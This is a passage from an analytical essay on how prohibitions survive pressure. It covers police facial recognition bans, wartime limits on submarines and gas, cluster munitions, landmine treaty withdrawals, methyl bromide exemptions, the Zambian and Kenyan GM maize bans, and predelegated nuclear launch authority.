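Virginia's ban was even shorter. The state prohibited local police from using facial recognition in 2021, then authorised its use in July 2022. Reuters linked such reversals to rising crime and to lobbying by the companies that make the software. But as of May 2025, Virginia, three other states and at least 19 cities elsewhere explicitly barred their police from using live facial recognition.

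San Francisco's ban dates from 2019. In March 2024 its voters passed a ballot measure, Proposition E, that loosened the city's controls on police surveillance technology more generally. The Washington Post still counted San Francisco among the places with a facial recognition ban in May 2025. It had also found that officers there and in Austin, Texas, got around their bans by quietly asking police in neighbouring towns without bans to run the searches.

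Milwaukee offers the strongest evidence of police obeying a ban. Blake (2026) reports in *Despite MPD ban, facial recognition technology is still present* that the city's police no longer use facial recognition, although cases that involved it are still going through the courts. The ban was in force in September 2026, but it has not been severely tested, because crime has fallen across much of the country since New Orleans and Virginia relaxed their bans. San Francisco's experience is also a reason to check whether Milwaukee's officers ask other forces to run searches for them.

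The scope of a ban may matter more than its legal form. Virginia passed its ban as a state law and New Orleans as a city ordinance, and each lasted less than two years. Both places then adopted nearly the same compromise, allowing searches after a crime but not live scanning. A ban on live scanning is easier to obey because detectives keep the tool they use most. That is probably one reason Virginia still had such a ban in 2025, although falling crime must have helped too.

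Some police forces have refrained from using live facial recognition even without a ban. According to Stanley, police in Tampa, Florida, tried it on a busy street in 2001, and logs obtained by the ACLU showed many errors and no correct identifications from the police database. The push for the technology that followed the September 11 attacks then faded. Chicago and Detroit later bought similar systems but never switched them on, after realising how much opposition they would face. The software has since improved, which weakens Tampa's reason for stopping, and public opposition depends on people knowing that the cameras are there.

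In New Orleans, few of the people who could have objected to the facial recognition alerts knew about them. The pesticide campaigners who took Belgium to court, by contrast, could read the permits they were challenging. When an alert from Project NOLA led to an arrest, the police report usually did not disclose that a camera had identified the man, so his lawyer had nothing to contest. Wollenweber found out through records requests, but the police department itself ruled on his complaint.

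## Weapons bans in wartime

A government may fear that keeping a weapons ban in wartime will make it lose the war. That is a stronger reason to break a restriction than the unsolved crimes that may result when a city bans police facial recognition. Weapons bans therefore show how long a restriction lasts when there is very strong pressure to break it.

Between the world wars, governments singled out three methods of warfare as especially inhumane: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and poison gas. Britain and Germany both went to war in 1939 wanting to limit all three. In his 1995 book *Cooperation under Fire*, the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compares what followed. Submarine warfare escalated shortly after the fighting began and the restraint on bombing lasted about a year, but neither country used gas against the other in battle. Because the same governments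 were fighting the same war, differences in the stakes cannot explain the different outcomes.

### The submarine rule

A 1936 international agreement allowed a submarine to sink a merchant ship only after putting the ship's passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only in suitable weather and with land or another vessel nearby.

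The rule allowed submarines to attack trade, but they could hardly comply with it and still do so effectively. A 1932 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional society for naval officers, pointed out that a submarine at sea had nowhere safe to put a ship's crew, and that on the surface it was too slow and lightly armed to stop many merchant ships. Surfacing also meant giving up concealment, its main advantage.

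Even so, Germany began the war with strict orders to obey the limits on submarine attacks, though the orders failed on the day Britain declared war. According to *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994), Hitler hoped to avoid conflict with Britain and America, and remembered that unrestricted submarine attacks had helped bring the United States into the First World War.

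| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 September 1939 | A German submarine torpedoes the British liner *Athenia* against orders, killing 112 people |
| 22 September 1939 | A German naval staff paper suggests letting captains sink darkened ships and log them as mistaken for warships |
| 1 October 1939 | Britain announces that its merchant ships have orders to ram submarines if possible |
| Mid-October 1939 | Germany lets submarines attack identified British and French merchant ships without warning |
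| December 1939 | Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commands the submarines, orders captains not to rescue survivors |
| 8 May 1940 | Britain announces that its forces will sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway |
| 17 August 1940 | Germany declares a blockade zone around Britain in which it will also sink neutral ships |

Each side used the other's conduct to justify its next step. Britain treated the sinking of the *Athenia* as deliberate and responded with defensive measures, some of which strained the agreement. German submariners then cited those measures when they asked their superiors to lift the remaining limits.

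At the Nuremberg trials in 1946, Dönitz's lawyers argued that stopping to rescue people would have endangered his submarines. The judges replied, in the judgment reproduced by the history site PHDN, that a captain who could not rescue a ship's crew had to let the ship "pass harmless before his periscope". They found that Dönitz had broken the agreement by ordering crews not to rescue survivors and by sinking neutral ships in declared zones. They did not find him guilty for attacks on armed British merchant ships, which had been reporting submarine positions to the navy. They did not base his sentence on these breaches, because Britain had issued the Skagerrak order and the American admiral Chester Nimitz had confirmed that the United States fought the same way in the Pacific.

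The United States had skipped the gradual steps. It had defended the freedom of civilian ships at sea since its founding, but reversed that policy about four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began. HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of a book by the naval officer Joel Holwitt, records that the navy's chief, Admiral Harold Stark, sent the order at 5:52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December 1941: "Execute against Japan Unrestricted Air and Submarine Warfare".

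The agreement remained legally in force throughout the Pacific war but was not followed. It has never been repealed, and the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, in *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936*, lists it as still in force, with 53 parties.

### Gas and its exceptions

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war. Most governments joined on condition that the ban would not bind them against an enemy who broke it, so in effect they promised only not to use gas first. Britain and Germany repeated that promise in 1939, while both prepared to use gas if the other side used it first.

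The restraint on using gas held only in battles between powers that could all make it. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36. Japan, which had signed the Geneva Protocol but not ratified it, used gas against Chinese troops many times from 1937 onwards. Germany murdered huge numbers of prisoners, most of them Jews, in gas chambers.

The restraint on using gas held even though several incidents could have ended it. In September 1939, Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas, killing and injuring German soldiers. The German army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and a general stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In December 1943, German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs. Gas spread through the harbour and over the town, and the Allies at first tried to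 conceal what it was. At Anzio, also in Italy, a German shell released gas from an Allied depot towards German lines. The Allied commander told his German opponent, who believed him, that it was an accident.

Britain also overlooked gas attacks on China, which helped preserve the restraint between Britain and its enemies. By 1942 it had reports that left little doubt Japan was using gas there, but the army preferred to ignore them because retaliation might bring gas attacks on India. Legro writes that Britain's military chiefs still refused to accept the evidence in 1944, when India was no longer in danger.

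### Why gas stayed in reserve

Fear of retaliation could explain much of this record. Ethiopia and China could not retaliate with gas, while Britain and Germany could have gassed each other's cities. Germany had developed nerve agents and wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too. Submarine warfare left less room for retaliation. The British fleet cleared much of Germany's merchant shipping from the seas early in the war, so Germany had little trade left to protect. Japan depended on imports by sea and could do less damage to American trade than American submarines could do to Japanese trade.

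Deterrence explains Germany's restraint less well at the end of the war. In 1945 Germany faced destruction, yet it gave chemical stocks priority on scarce transport so that no accident would give the Allies a pretext to use gas. Its army proposed telling the Allies where the depots were, but Hitler refused. This is only partly evidence against deterrence, because gas could still have harmed German soldiers and civilians. In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald argue that deterrence alone explains neither this restraint nor the later non-use of nuclear weapons, and that moral norms must be part of the explanation.

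Gas's limited usefulness might explain some of the restraint in the Second World War, but it can't easily explain why Germany didn't use gas against the Normandy landings in June 1944. German plans in 1940 relied on fast-moving columns, and gas would have clogged their supply lines and slowed them down. British bomber commanders preferred explosives and incendiaries, which they knew how to use. But by June 1944 Germany was defending fixed positions, and the American general Omar Bradley later wrote that even a little gas on Omaha Beach might have made the Allies lose their foothold there.

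How useful commanders expected submarines to be is a better guide to the fate of the submarine rule than how useful they were at first. In 1939 Germany had only 26 ocean-going submarines and could keep about a third of them on station, so it initially gained little from breaking the rule. *Execute Against Japan* (Holwitt, 2009) describes how, when the United States abandoned its own long-held principle, its torpedoes often ran too deep, exploded too early or failed to explode when they hit. American submarines eventually sank more than half of the merchant tonnage that Japan lost.

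Legro's own explanation is military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the right way to fight. The German submarine force trained its captains to be aggressive and to attack trade. The captains knew so little about sparing merchant ships that they needed instructions on the eve of war. The British navy revered battleships and saw submarines as a weapon for weaker countries. In December 1939 the British submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* about 2,000 yards away, surfaced and ordered it to stop, as the rule required. A German aircraft then chased the submarine off. The *Bremen* was carrying troops, so the *Salmon* could lawfully have torpedoed it.

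Culture also explains why Germany and Britain reacted differently to early bombing. Germany's air force existed mainly to support its army, and it ignored the first British raids on German towns in May 1940. Britain's air force had promoted bombing enemy morale for two decades. When German crews bombed London by mistake that August, Churchill ordered an attack on Berlin the next day.

Legro tests his cultural theory and three rivals on seven such episodes from the two countries. His theory predicts all seven correctly. Traditional organisation theory, which holds that any armed force will favour escalation, predicts three. Legro chose and scored the episodes himself, so the results call for some caution. The American order also fits his theory poorly, since he says the interwar United States neglected the submarine much as Britain did. If culture decided the matter, Stark should have been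 slow to send submarines against trade. In Britain, culture delayed unrestricted attacks by about seven months but did not prevent them.

Another problem, raised by a reviewer quoted on the publisher's page for Legro's book, is that he leaves open where military preferences come from. *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (Price, 1995) suggests part of an answer. The legal ban helped keep gas a low priority for the German armed forces, so soldiers may have disliked gas partly because diplomats had already condemned it. Delegates at The Hague in 1899 banned asphyxiating shells before anybody had developed them, and the older rule against poison was so widely accepted that they saw no need to defend it. Over time, using gas became a mark of an "uncivilized" country.

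The taboo against gas did not prevent its use in the First World War, and submarine attacks on liners also caused public revulsion, so stigma alone can't explain why the ban on gas held in the Second World War when the limits on submarine warfare didn't. The effect of stigma is also hard to separate from the fear of retaliation, because Italy and Japan used gas on people they considered inferior who also couldn't respond with gas.

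Price attributes the non-use of gas in the Second World War partly to luck. American restraint towards Japan weakened late in the war, after President Roosevelt, a firm opponent of gas, had died and racist propaganda had made its use more acceptable to the public. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, examines General George Marshall's 1945 proposal to use chemical weapons against the Japanese, and argues that a taboo influences leaders much less when it conflicts with another strong duty. Saving their own soldiers is a likely example. The war ended before it became clear how far the United States would go. Later politicians treated non-use as proof of how terrible gas was. At a US Senate hearing in 1990, one argument against Iraq's chemical weapons was that even Hitler had not used them.

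The economist Thomas Schelling offered a simpler explanation, quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*. Allowing "some gas" leads to arguments about how much, where and on whom, while "no gas" is "simple and unambiguous", so enemies can both recognise the limit even if they cannot negotiate. Schelling said that only the threat of reciprocal use enforced that limit.

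The submarine rule allowed submarines to sink merchant ships in certain circumstances, so the two sides could argue about whether a ship was armed, had resisted or belonged to the enemy's warning system. Germany widened the category of ships that could be sunk step by step, and Britain gave it arguments for doing so. A complete ban on submarines might have been clearer. Britain had proposed one at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, but other powers refused.

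A total ban also has drawbacks. If every breach is obvious, each one may seem to demand a reply. Gas did appear on the battlefield at Jasło and Anzio, and restraint lasted because officers on both sides preferred to believe the incidents were accidents. People can also argue over what a total ban covers. The United States used tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam but maintained that this was not chemical warfare.

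Retaliation and the clear line together seem to explain most of the difference between the two cases. Culture best explains why neither side exploited the accidents.

### Cluster munitions and a missed deadline

A cluster munition scatters many small bombs over a wide area. Some fail to explode and can kill civilians years later. In 2008 more than a hundred countries agreed on a treaty banning almost all cluster munitions. The United States stayed out and instead decided that, from the end of 2018, its forces would use only those that left no more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. Until then, senior commanders could still approve the use of older, less reliable ones.

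In November 2017, the Defense Department dropped the deadline, then thirteen months away, because it would not have enough safer weapons in time. Ten years had seemed long enough to develop them. Commanders could keep approving the old stock until replacements arrived, with no new deadline. Officials did not want to face a major war, for instance in Korea, without either the old weapons or the new ones. The 1 per cent standard remained a goal for new purchases.

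By the summer of 2023, Ukraine was firing artillery shells faster than its allies could make them, and the United States had large stocks of old cluster shells. Congress had barred exports of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 per cent, so President Biden used a national security waiver to send them. He described the shells as a stopgap until factories could produce enough ordinary ones. Ukraine promised in writing to avoid cities, record where it fired the shells and clear the ground afterwards.

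The Defense Department said the shells it sent had a failure rate of no more than 2.35 per cent, but mine-clearance teams have often reported rates of 10 per cent or more for such weapons. One common type of shell holds 72 bomblets, so a thousand shells scatter 72,000.

| Failure rate | Unexploded bomblets per 1,000 shells |
|---|---|
| 1% (the 2008 limit) | 720 |
| 2.35% (the department's figure) | 1,692 |
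| 10% (a rate that clearance teams have reported) | 7,200 |

Supporters of the transfer replied that Russia was already using cluster munitions with much higher failure rates, and that the land at risk was Ukraine's own. This is a serious argument because the government asking for the weapons would have to live with the unexploded munitions, although farmers and children near the front had no say in the decision. Germany, Britain and Canada, all members of the treaty, repeated their opposition to the weapons but did not stop the transfer.

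The United States broke no treaty, and its officials changed or waived each domestic limit openly. They removed the 2018 deadline before it took effect, so it was never seriously tested. The deadline depended on a safer weapon being ready, but there was no penalty for missing it. Because the old shells were still in storage when the shortage came, officials had to choose between sending them and leaving Ukrainian guns short of ammunition.

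### Leaving the landmine treaty

The Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines, is close to Schelling's "none". Its members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer the mines, and states cannot join with reservations. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed it in December 1997. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left, with Poland the last to leave, on 20 February 2026.

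All five countries border Russia, which never joined the ban, and they cited worsening security. FOI, the Swedish defence research agency, looks more closely at Finland in *Från umbärlig till nödvändig* ("From dispensable to necessary"). It finds that the largest factor was a new assessment of how Russia fights, based on the war in Ukraine. Political shifts in Finland and the United States also contributed, as did Finland's economy and population. Mines can slow attacking infantry and let a small army hold a long border with fewer soldiers. The reciprocity that Schelling thought essential was missing, since keeping the ban did nothing to restrain Russia.

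Opponents' main argument is that mines harm civilians. In *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) warns of civilian casualties and weaker humanitarian protections. In *Painostuskampanja yrittää estää Suomen ja Puolan miinahankinnat*, Perttula (2026) reports that campaigners against the Finnish and Polish purchases have written to the UN secretary-general, EU officials, the Red Cross and foreign ministers. Global Rift cites a count of at least 6,929 people killed or injured worldwide by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, the most since 2020. That count is little evidence of the withdrawals' effects, because the five countries had not yet laid any mines. Finland says it will keep its mines in storage in peacetime.

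A practical objection is that Sweden, which cooperates closely with Finland on defence, remains in the treaty and interprets it strictly. FOI expects this to make joint operations difficult, because Swedish forces will have to avoid helping their allies use a weapon that Sweden forbids.

The five withdrawals were lawful. The treaty lets a member leave six months after giving notice and explaining its reasons, and each of the five waited out that period. A country that violates the treaty is still bound by the rule it breaks, and if it does so secretly, other countries keep relying on its promise. When a country withdraws lawfully, others know it is leaving and have time to object, but any mines it later lays are just as dangerous to civilians.

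Ukraine's position is much harder to defend in law. Under the treaty, a member that is at war when its six-month notice period ends stays bound until the war is over. Because Ukraine could not withdraw during the war, it announced a suspension for as long as the fighting lasted. Global Rift reports that the UN, Canada and legal specialists reject the suspension because the treaty does not allow one. Ukraine can answer that it is fighting for survival against an enemy that uses mines freely, but a ban on wartime exit would have little effect if being at war were enough to excuse a member from it.

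That clause protects the ban from panicked withdrawals during a war, but it may also have encouraged Russia's other neighbours to leave early. A country that expected to need mines had to give notice at least six months before a war began, without knowing whether one would come.

Finland has to rebuild its mine stockpile after leaving the treaty, because it destroyed more than a million mines by the end of 2015 to comply. It now plans to buy a million for about €100 million. Newdick (2026), in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*, reports that it is moving to restart domestic production. Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, expects contracts by late 2027 and production from 2028, and suggests that the reversal complicates Finland's campaign for international controls on AI. *Финляндия закупит миллион противопехотных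 мин* (The Moscow Times, 2026), citing the Finnish broadcaster Yle, says instead that Finland should finish restocking by 2028.

On either schedule, the old ban will affect what Finland's army can do for about two years or more after it stopped being law there. The United States had kept its old cluster shells, and the first reached Ukraine within a week of the announcement.

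## Keeping a ban by improving what it allows

American officials would have had less reason to drop their cluster munitions deadline if the safer shells had been ready in time. A ban makes people give up whatever the forbidden method could achieve that the permitted alternative can't. Improving the alternative reduces that loss, which gives people less reason to ask for an exemption.

Suppose a strawberry grower earns $10,000 a hectare with a banned fumigant and $7,000 with the best legal substitute, and that applying for an exemption costs $1,000 a hectare in trials and paperwork. The exemption is worth $3,000, so the grower applies. If researchers raise the substitute's earnings to $9,500, the exemption is worth only $500 and the grower stops applying. Raising the cost of an application to $3,500 would also stop the applications, but it would leave the grower $2,000 worse off and still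 wanting the ban repealed. A fall in applications therefore does not by itself show that the substitute has improved.

This approach can fail in two ways. A substitute that works in an ordinary year may fail in a surge because there isn't enough of it. The banned method may also improve, which is a much greater concern with AI than with an old fumigant, since human review would have to improve quickly just to keep the gap from widening.

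### Methyl bromide

Growers used methyl bromide, a highly toxic gas, to kill pests, weeds and diseases in soil, and others used it on stored crops and buildings. It also damages the ozone layer. In 1992 governments added it to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). Developed countries had to stop producing and importing it for most purposes by 2005, and developing countries by 2015.

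After those dates a country could ask for a critical-use exemption. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6* allowed one only if losing the gas would cause "a significant market disruption" and the user had no technically and economically feasible alternative that was acceptable for health and the environment. The government also had to keep use and emissions as low as feasible and show that existing stocks could not meet the need. Developed countries had to show that they were running research programmes to develop and deploy substitutes that would make the exemption unnecessary.

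In the United States, according to the EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, the agency invited users to apply every year, the government decided which applications to put forward, and the treaty's members authorised an amount. The agency then issued a rule allowing production. Each round took up to three years.

Before the treaty's members voted, each request was examined by a specialist committee of its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), whose members must disclose their interests. The committee could recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing, or send the request back for more information, according to TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). The committee judged whether alternatives were feasible, but Decision IX/6 left the requesting government to judge market disruption.

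The committee could recommend a smaller amount of methyl bromide even where no complete substitute existed. A heavy dose of the nearly pure gas under ordinary plastic sheeting uses 39.2 grams per square metre of soil. Mixing it half and half with chloropicrin, another fumigant, and covering the soil with a less permeable film can cut the methyl bromide to 10 grams, about a quarter as much. In trials, this dose was adequate in many situations.

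The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7* provides a separate route for emergencies. A country need only notify the secretariat before using up to 20 tonnes, and the panel reviews the case afterwards. At 200 kilograms a hectare, that would treat 100 hectares.

The table shows how many tonnes the treaty's members authorised for critical uses in developed countries. The figures up to 2024 come from TEAP, and the last comes from the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*.

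| Year | All developed countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | 9,553 |
| 2006 | 13,418 | 8,082 |
| 2007 | 9,161 | 6,749 |
| 2008 | 6,990 | 5,356 |
| 2009 | 5,255 | 4,262 |
| 2010 | 3,863 | 3,235 |
| 2011 | 2,343 | 2,055 |
| 2012 | 1,261 | 994 |
| 2013 | 611 | 562 |
| 2014 | 484 | 442 |
| 2015 | 412 | 377 |
| 2016 | 270 | 235 |
| 2017–2023 | 34 to 35 a year | 0 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 0 |
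| 2025 | 2.85 | 0 |

No country asked for an exemption in 2026, according to TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026). The exemptions lasted two decades, but in the end they were "limited, temporary derogations", as the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.II/1* had called them.

### Better substitutes or stricter review?

Governments requested 18,704 tonnes for 2005 and 484 tonnes for 2014. The members authorised 14 to 16 per cent less than governments requested each year from 2005 to 2009, and the full amount for 2014. The share refused did not grow as requests fell, which suggests that tougher review did not cause the fall.

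But a steady refusal rate can still cut exemptions substantially over time if each request starts from the previous year's exemption. The committee did use the latest exemption as its baseline, and the treaty's members had told governments to avoid increases. If requests did start from that baseline, the cuts that members made for 2006 to 2014 would have lowered exemptions by 72 per cent on their own. Governments also tended to request less than they had received the year before, which alone would have lowered exemptions by 89 per cent. Together, these reductions produce the actual fall of 97 per cent. Review therefore mattered, but less than the smaller requests, though governments may have trimmed some of those because they expected a refusal.

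There is some direct evidence of substitution. The EPA's *List of Critical Uses* names ginger, tobacco, cocoa beans, pistachios and golf courses among the American uses that had dropped off the list as users moved to alternatives. The US government was less specific about why its total request for 2009 was smaller. *2009 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide* attributes the decrease to new alternatives "and other factors".

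Old stock was probably one of those factors. American companies held 9,974 tonnes in 2005, more than the country's whole exemption for that year. TEAP warns that people using up stockpiles can look as if they have switched, so the early figures are hard to interpret. The later figures are more convincing, because the stocks that developed countries report have since become small and American strawberry and tomato growers are still in business.

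The last few tonnes took surprisingly long to remove. Canada's remaining user was a Prince Edward Island nursery that raises strawberry runners, the young plants that fruit growers buy. Its allowance stayed at 5.261 tonnes a year from 2011 to 2020. Growers elsewhere in Canada could use chloropicrin alone, but the provincial government forbade this because the island depends on groundwater and has sandy soil. Yet the mixture the province allowed was one-third chloropicrin, and tests of nearby wells since 2015 had detected neither chemical. The allowance fell only when the nursery began moving production indoors, without soil, and Canada adopted a plan to end this use by 2026.

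Developing countries had less left to do when their deadline came. TEAP reports that they had replaced 91.5 per cent of their controlled uses by 2015, largely through projects paid for by the treaty's Multilateral Fund, other governments and national budgets. The fund covers developing countries' extra costs of complying. Their exemptions peaked at 388 tonnes in 2016. Besides the money, they had the advantage of ten more years than richer countries, and they could copy methods that growers there had already tested.

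### The uses outside the phase-out

The phase-out never covered quarantine and pre-shipment treatments, which kill pests in traded goods such as logs and fruit. Countries reported using about 8,000 tonnes for these purposes in 2024, half the total critical-use exemptions for developed countries in 2005. TEAP considers several alternatives safer and at least as effective for pre-shipment treatment. People still use the gas, which suggests that a good substitute may not displace a method that is, or should be, forbidden unless a rule also pushes people to switch.

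New Zealand provided such a push by tightening its national limits on exposure and emissions. Its reported use of methyl bromide fell from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 tonnes in 2024, as exporters stripped the bark from logs, used another gas, or used less methyl bromide in each treatment. Equipment to capture methyl bromide after fumigation made it more expensive to use, so stripping bark became competitive. Part of the fall was only a change of location, because some logs are now treated on arrival in India.

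The scope of the exemption also matters. The United States is the only country that counts treating nursery soil with methyl bromide as quarantine, and its reported use for this purpose was up to 1,476 tonnes in 2009. Nurseries elsewhere had to go through the critical-use process for the same work. The American use has probably declined since, but the committee has no accurate figures. Publications from China have also reported an estimated 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes of unexplained emissions a year, and the committee does not know their source. The amount of methyl bromide in the atmosphere has been roughly level since 2019.

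### Zambia refuses modified maize

Unlike methyl bromide users, who had years of warning, Zambia had to find a permitted alternative during a food crisis in 2002. Poor harvests, poverty and HIV/AIDS had left 15.3 million people in six southern African countries at risk of famine, according to *Foreign Assistance* (2003), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. About 2.8 million of them were in Zambia, where the cereal harvest was a third below its five-year average.

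The United States was the largest donor, and its maize could contain genetically modified (GM) kernels. Governments in the region worried that farmers would plant some of these kernels and that the resulting plants would cross with local varieties. Milling prevents this because flour cannot grow. Mantell (2002) reported that Malawi and Zimbabwe accepted GM maize on condition that it was milled. The compromise was cheap, but at the mills in Bulawayo, Zimbabwe, 8 per cent of the maize was lost, on top of the milling charge. Milling also allowed vitamins and minerals to be added.

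Zambia refused GM maize even when milled, because its government also doubted the maize was safe to eat. In the Mail & Guardian's *Zambia turns its nose up to US maize* (2002), its information minister called the refusal precautionary. President Levy Mwanawasa rejected the maize in August, sent scientists abroad to investigate, and confirmed the refusal in the autumn. The UN's World Food Programme had to remove GM maize already in the country.

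Zambia turned away 35,000 tonnes according to On Think Tanks, or 50,000 according to ReliefWeb. At the World Food Programme's planned ration of 400 grams of cereal per person a day, that would have fed 2.8 million people for 31 to 45 days. It was 10 to 14 per cent of the shortfall in Zambia's harvest.

The replacement food came mostly from elsewhere in the region. WFP (2003), the programme's own evaluation, records that by mid-June 2003 the programme had bought 334,000 tonnes of food in southern Africa for all six countries, including 280,000 tonnes from South Africa, at a total cost of $63 million. Cash made the switch possible because food bought nearby could arrive one to three months after a donation, while food shipped by donors took three to five. By the end of March 2003, commercial imports and food aid together had more than covered Zambia's cereal gap, though rural markets still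 ran short.

In the months before that, supplies stopped while the programme looked for other maize, and by November it had reached only 45 per cent of the people it meant to feed in Zambia. GAO cites a survey of Zambian households from August to December 2002, in which 78 per cent had cut the number of meals, 58 per cent had gone a whole day without food, and 32 per cent had sold more livestock than usual.

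It is much harder to say how much of this hunger the refusal caused. In Zimbabwe, which took milled GM maize, the programme had reached only 30 per cent of its target by November, while in Malawi it had reached nearly everyone. Late donations and poor roads delayed food across the region. According to the evaluation, "at no point in the operation was famine a reality". In surveys of young children in parts of four countries, including Zambia, acute malnutrition rates were mostly between 2 and 8 per cent, below the 10 to 15 per cent that would indicate a severe food crisis. But the surveys left out adults, and Zambia lacked the technical capacity to track nutrition over time. Nobody can credibly estimate how many deaths the refused maize would have prevented.

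### Was the refusal justified?

Supporters praised Zambia for standing up to American aid agencies and biotechnology companies, while critics called the decision irresponsible grandstanding, according to the Mail & Guardian's *GM food refusal sets precedent* (2002). Bowman notes in *Sovereignty, Risk and Biotechnology* (2015) that people still cite the episode in arguments over GM crops.

Robert Paarlberg, an American political scientist, gives a more commercial explanation. In his account, British supermarkets warned a Zambian exporter that it could lose sales of organic baby corn if GM maize entered the country, and growers took the problem to the president. Milling the maize would have dealt with any real risk to their crops, but it might not have reassured the supermarkets.

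The case for refusing whole kernels was fairly strong, because GM maize would have been hard to get rid of once farmers had planted it. The case for refusing flour was weaker, because it depended on a health risk with little evidence behind it, and the US government had repeatedly said the maize was safe. Zambians did eat far more maize than Americans, so the American record of eating it safely was not a perfect guide. But Mwanawasa refused the maize in August, before anyone had secured enough to replace it. GAO concluded that the refusal and the milling rules together "severely compromised the food aid pipeline". Zambia kept its ban partly because donors and South African farmers could replace the maize, and hungry households suffered until they did.

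### Kenya lifts its ban

Kenya's cabinet banned imports of GM food in 2012, after a French study reported tumours in rats fed GM maize. The journal later retracted the study, but the ban stayed. By October 2022, Kenya was in its worst drought in forty years, and more than four million Kenyans needed food aid. That month, President William Ruto's new cabinet lifted the ban and also allowed farmers to grow GM maize.

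The alternative that a ban permits can become scarcer even if the ban doesn't change. Kenya in 2022 was less able than Zambia in 2002 to buy non-GM maize. South African farmers had only just begun to grow GM maize for food in 2002, but by 2022 most of South Africa's maize was GM.

Opponents went to court, and in November 2022 the High Court suspended the cabinet's decision to lift the ban. The drought ended the following spring, so lifting the ban can have done little for the people who went hungry during it. In October 2023 another court dismissed a challenge by the Law Society of Kenya, finding no proof that GM food was harmful. The Kenya Peasants League, a farmers' group, pursued its own case, and in March 2025 the Court of Appeal again blocked GM imports until it decided the appeal. The judges considered safety, public consultation and the cabinet's powers. They mostly left ministers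 to judge whether Kenya could get enough maize without GM supplies.

### Conditions for a lasting alternative

A ban seems more likely to last if somebody pays for the alternative before the crisis. The Multilateral Fund and other governments did much of this for developing countries phasing out methyl bromide. Similarly, nuclear powers pay in peacetime for forces that can survive a first strike, so that nobody has to launch in a hurry. When the EU banned neonicotinoids, beet growers had no adequate substitute, and governments kept granting them exemptions. The evidence is thin because developing countries also had a later deadline for methyl bromide, which may have mattered as much as the funding. Zambia kept its ban with no replacement ready, so early funding is not strictly necessary, but the lack of it made the ban harder on hungry people.

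It also helps if someone other than the user or the ministry under pressure judges whether the alternative is good enough. The methyl bromide committee could tell a government that its growers needed less gas than they claimed, and recalculate the dose. Nobody did the equivalent for maize in Zambia or Kenya. Still, methyl bromide is only one case, and governments took the final vote. No similar phase-out without a committee exists for comparison, so we can't tell from the 72 per cent figure how much growers would have cut anyway.

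Finally, exemptions should shrink on a schedule. Canada's methyl bromide exemption stayed level for a decade, then fell every year from 2023 to 2025 under a plan with an end date. But the plan came when indoor growing was becoming practical, so the schedule may have resulted from the substitute. Australia instead tied its switch to trials in 2018 and 2019 and to the registration of alternatives, according to a decision published by the Ozone Secretariat. Its exemption stayed at about 29 tonnes a year until 2023, then ended in a single step. A schedule is also risky when demand can surge, because an allowance that suits an ordinary year may be too small in a bad one. The emergency provision for methyl bromide dealt with that risk, at least for outbreaks treatable with 20 tonnes.

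## Keeping people in nuclear launch decisions

The human role in launching nuclear weapons is probably the longest-running limit on automating a catastrophic decision. For most of its history, no treaty required it, whereas the Geneva Protocol supported the taboo against gas. Governments chose to keep people in the decision while under a kind of pressure that hiring more staff cannot relieve.

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take less than half as long. Detecting the launch, checking the alarm and reaching the leader all take part of that time. A leader who then waits to be sure may lose the missiles on the ground, the means of ordering a reply, or his life. He can reduce that risk by letting another person or a machine give the order.

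### Authority given in advance

The American rule had an exemption early on. The National Security Council's *Basic National Security Policy* of 1956 reserved the use of nuclear weapons to the president but let him authorise it in advance. President Eisenhower did so, first for air defence and then more broadly, as Burr (2001) describes in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. A handful of top commanders, including the head of the bomber force, could use nuclear weapons if they had no time or no way to reach higher authority. The triggers included a nuclear attack on the United States and a major assault on large American forces abroad. The authority lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president or whoever had replaced him.

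The instructions mostly did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces overseas. If Soviet-led troops had overrun the Americans in West Germany with only conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

Eisenhower worried about this and repeatedly tightened the wording. He said that delegating to a local commander would be "getting pretty far out", and he wanted nobody to assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to verify that a nuclear attack had occurred and to warn bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets. Missiles could not be recalled after a mistaken launch. Presidents were less cautious about air defence. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that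 collects declassified records, they accepted almost automatic use of nuclear weapons against incoming bombers.

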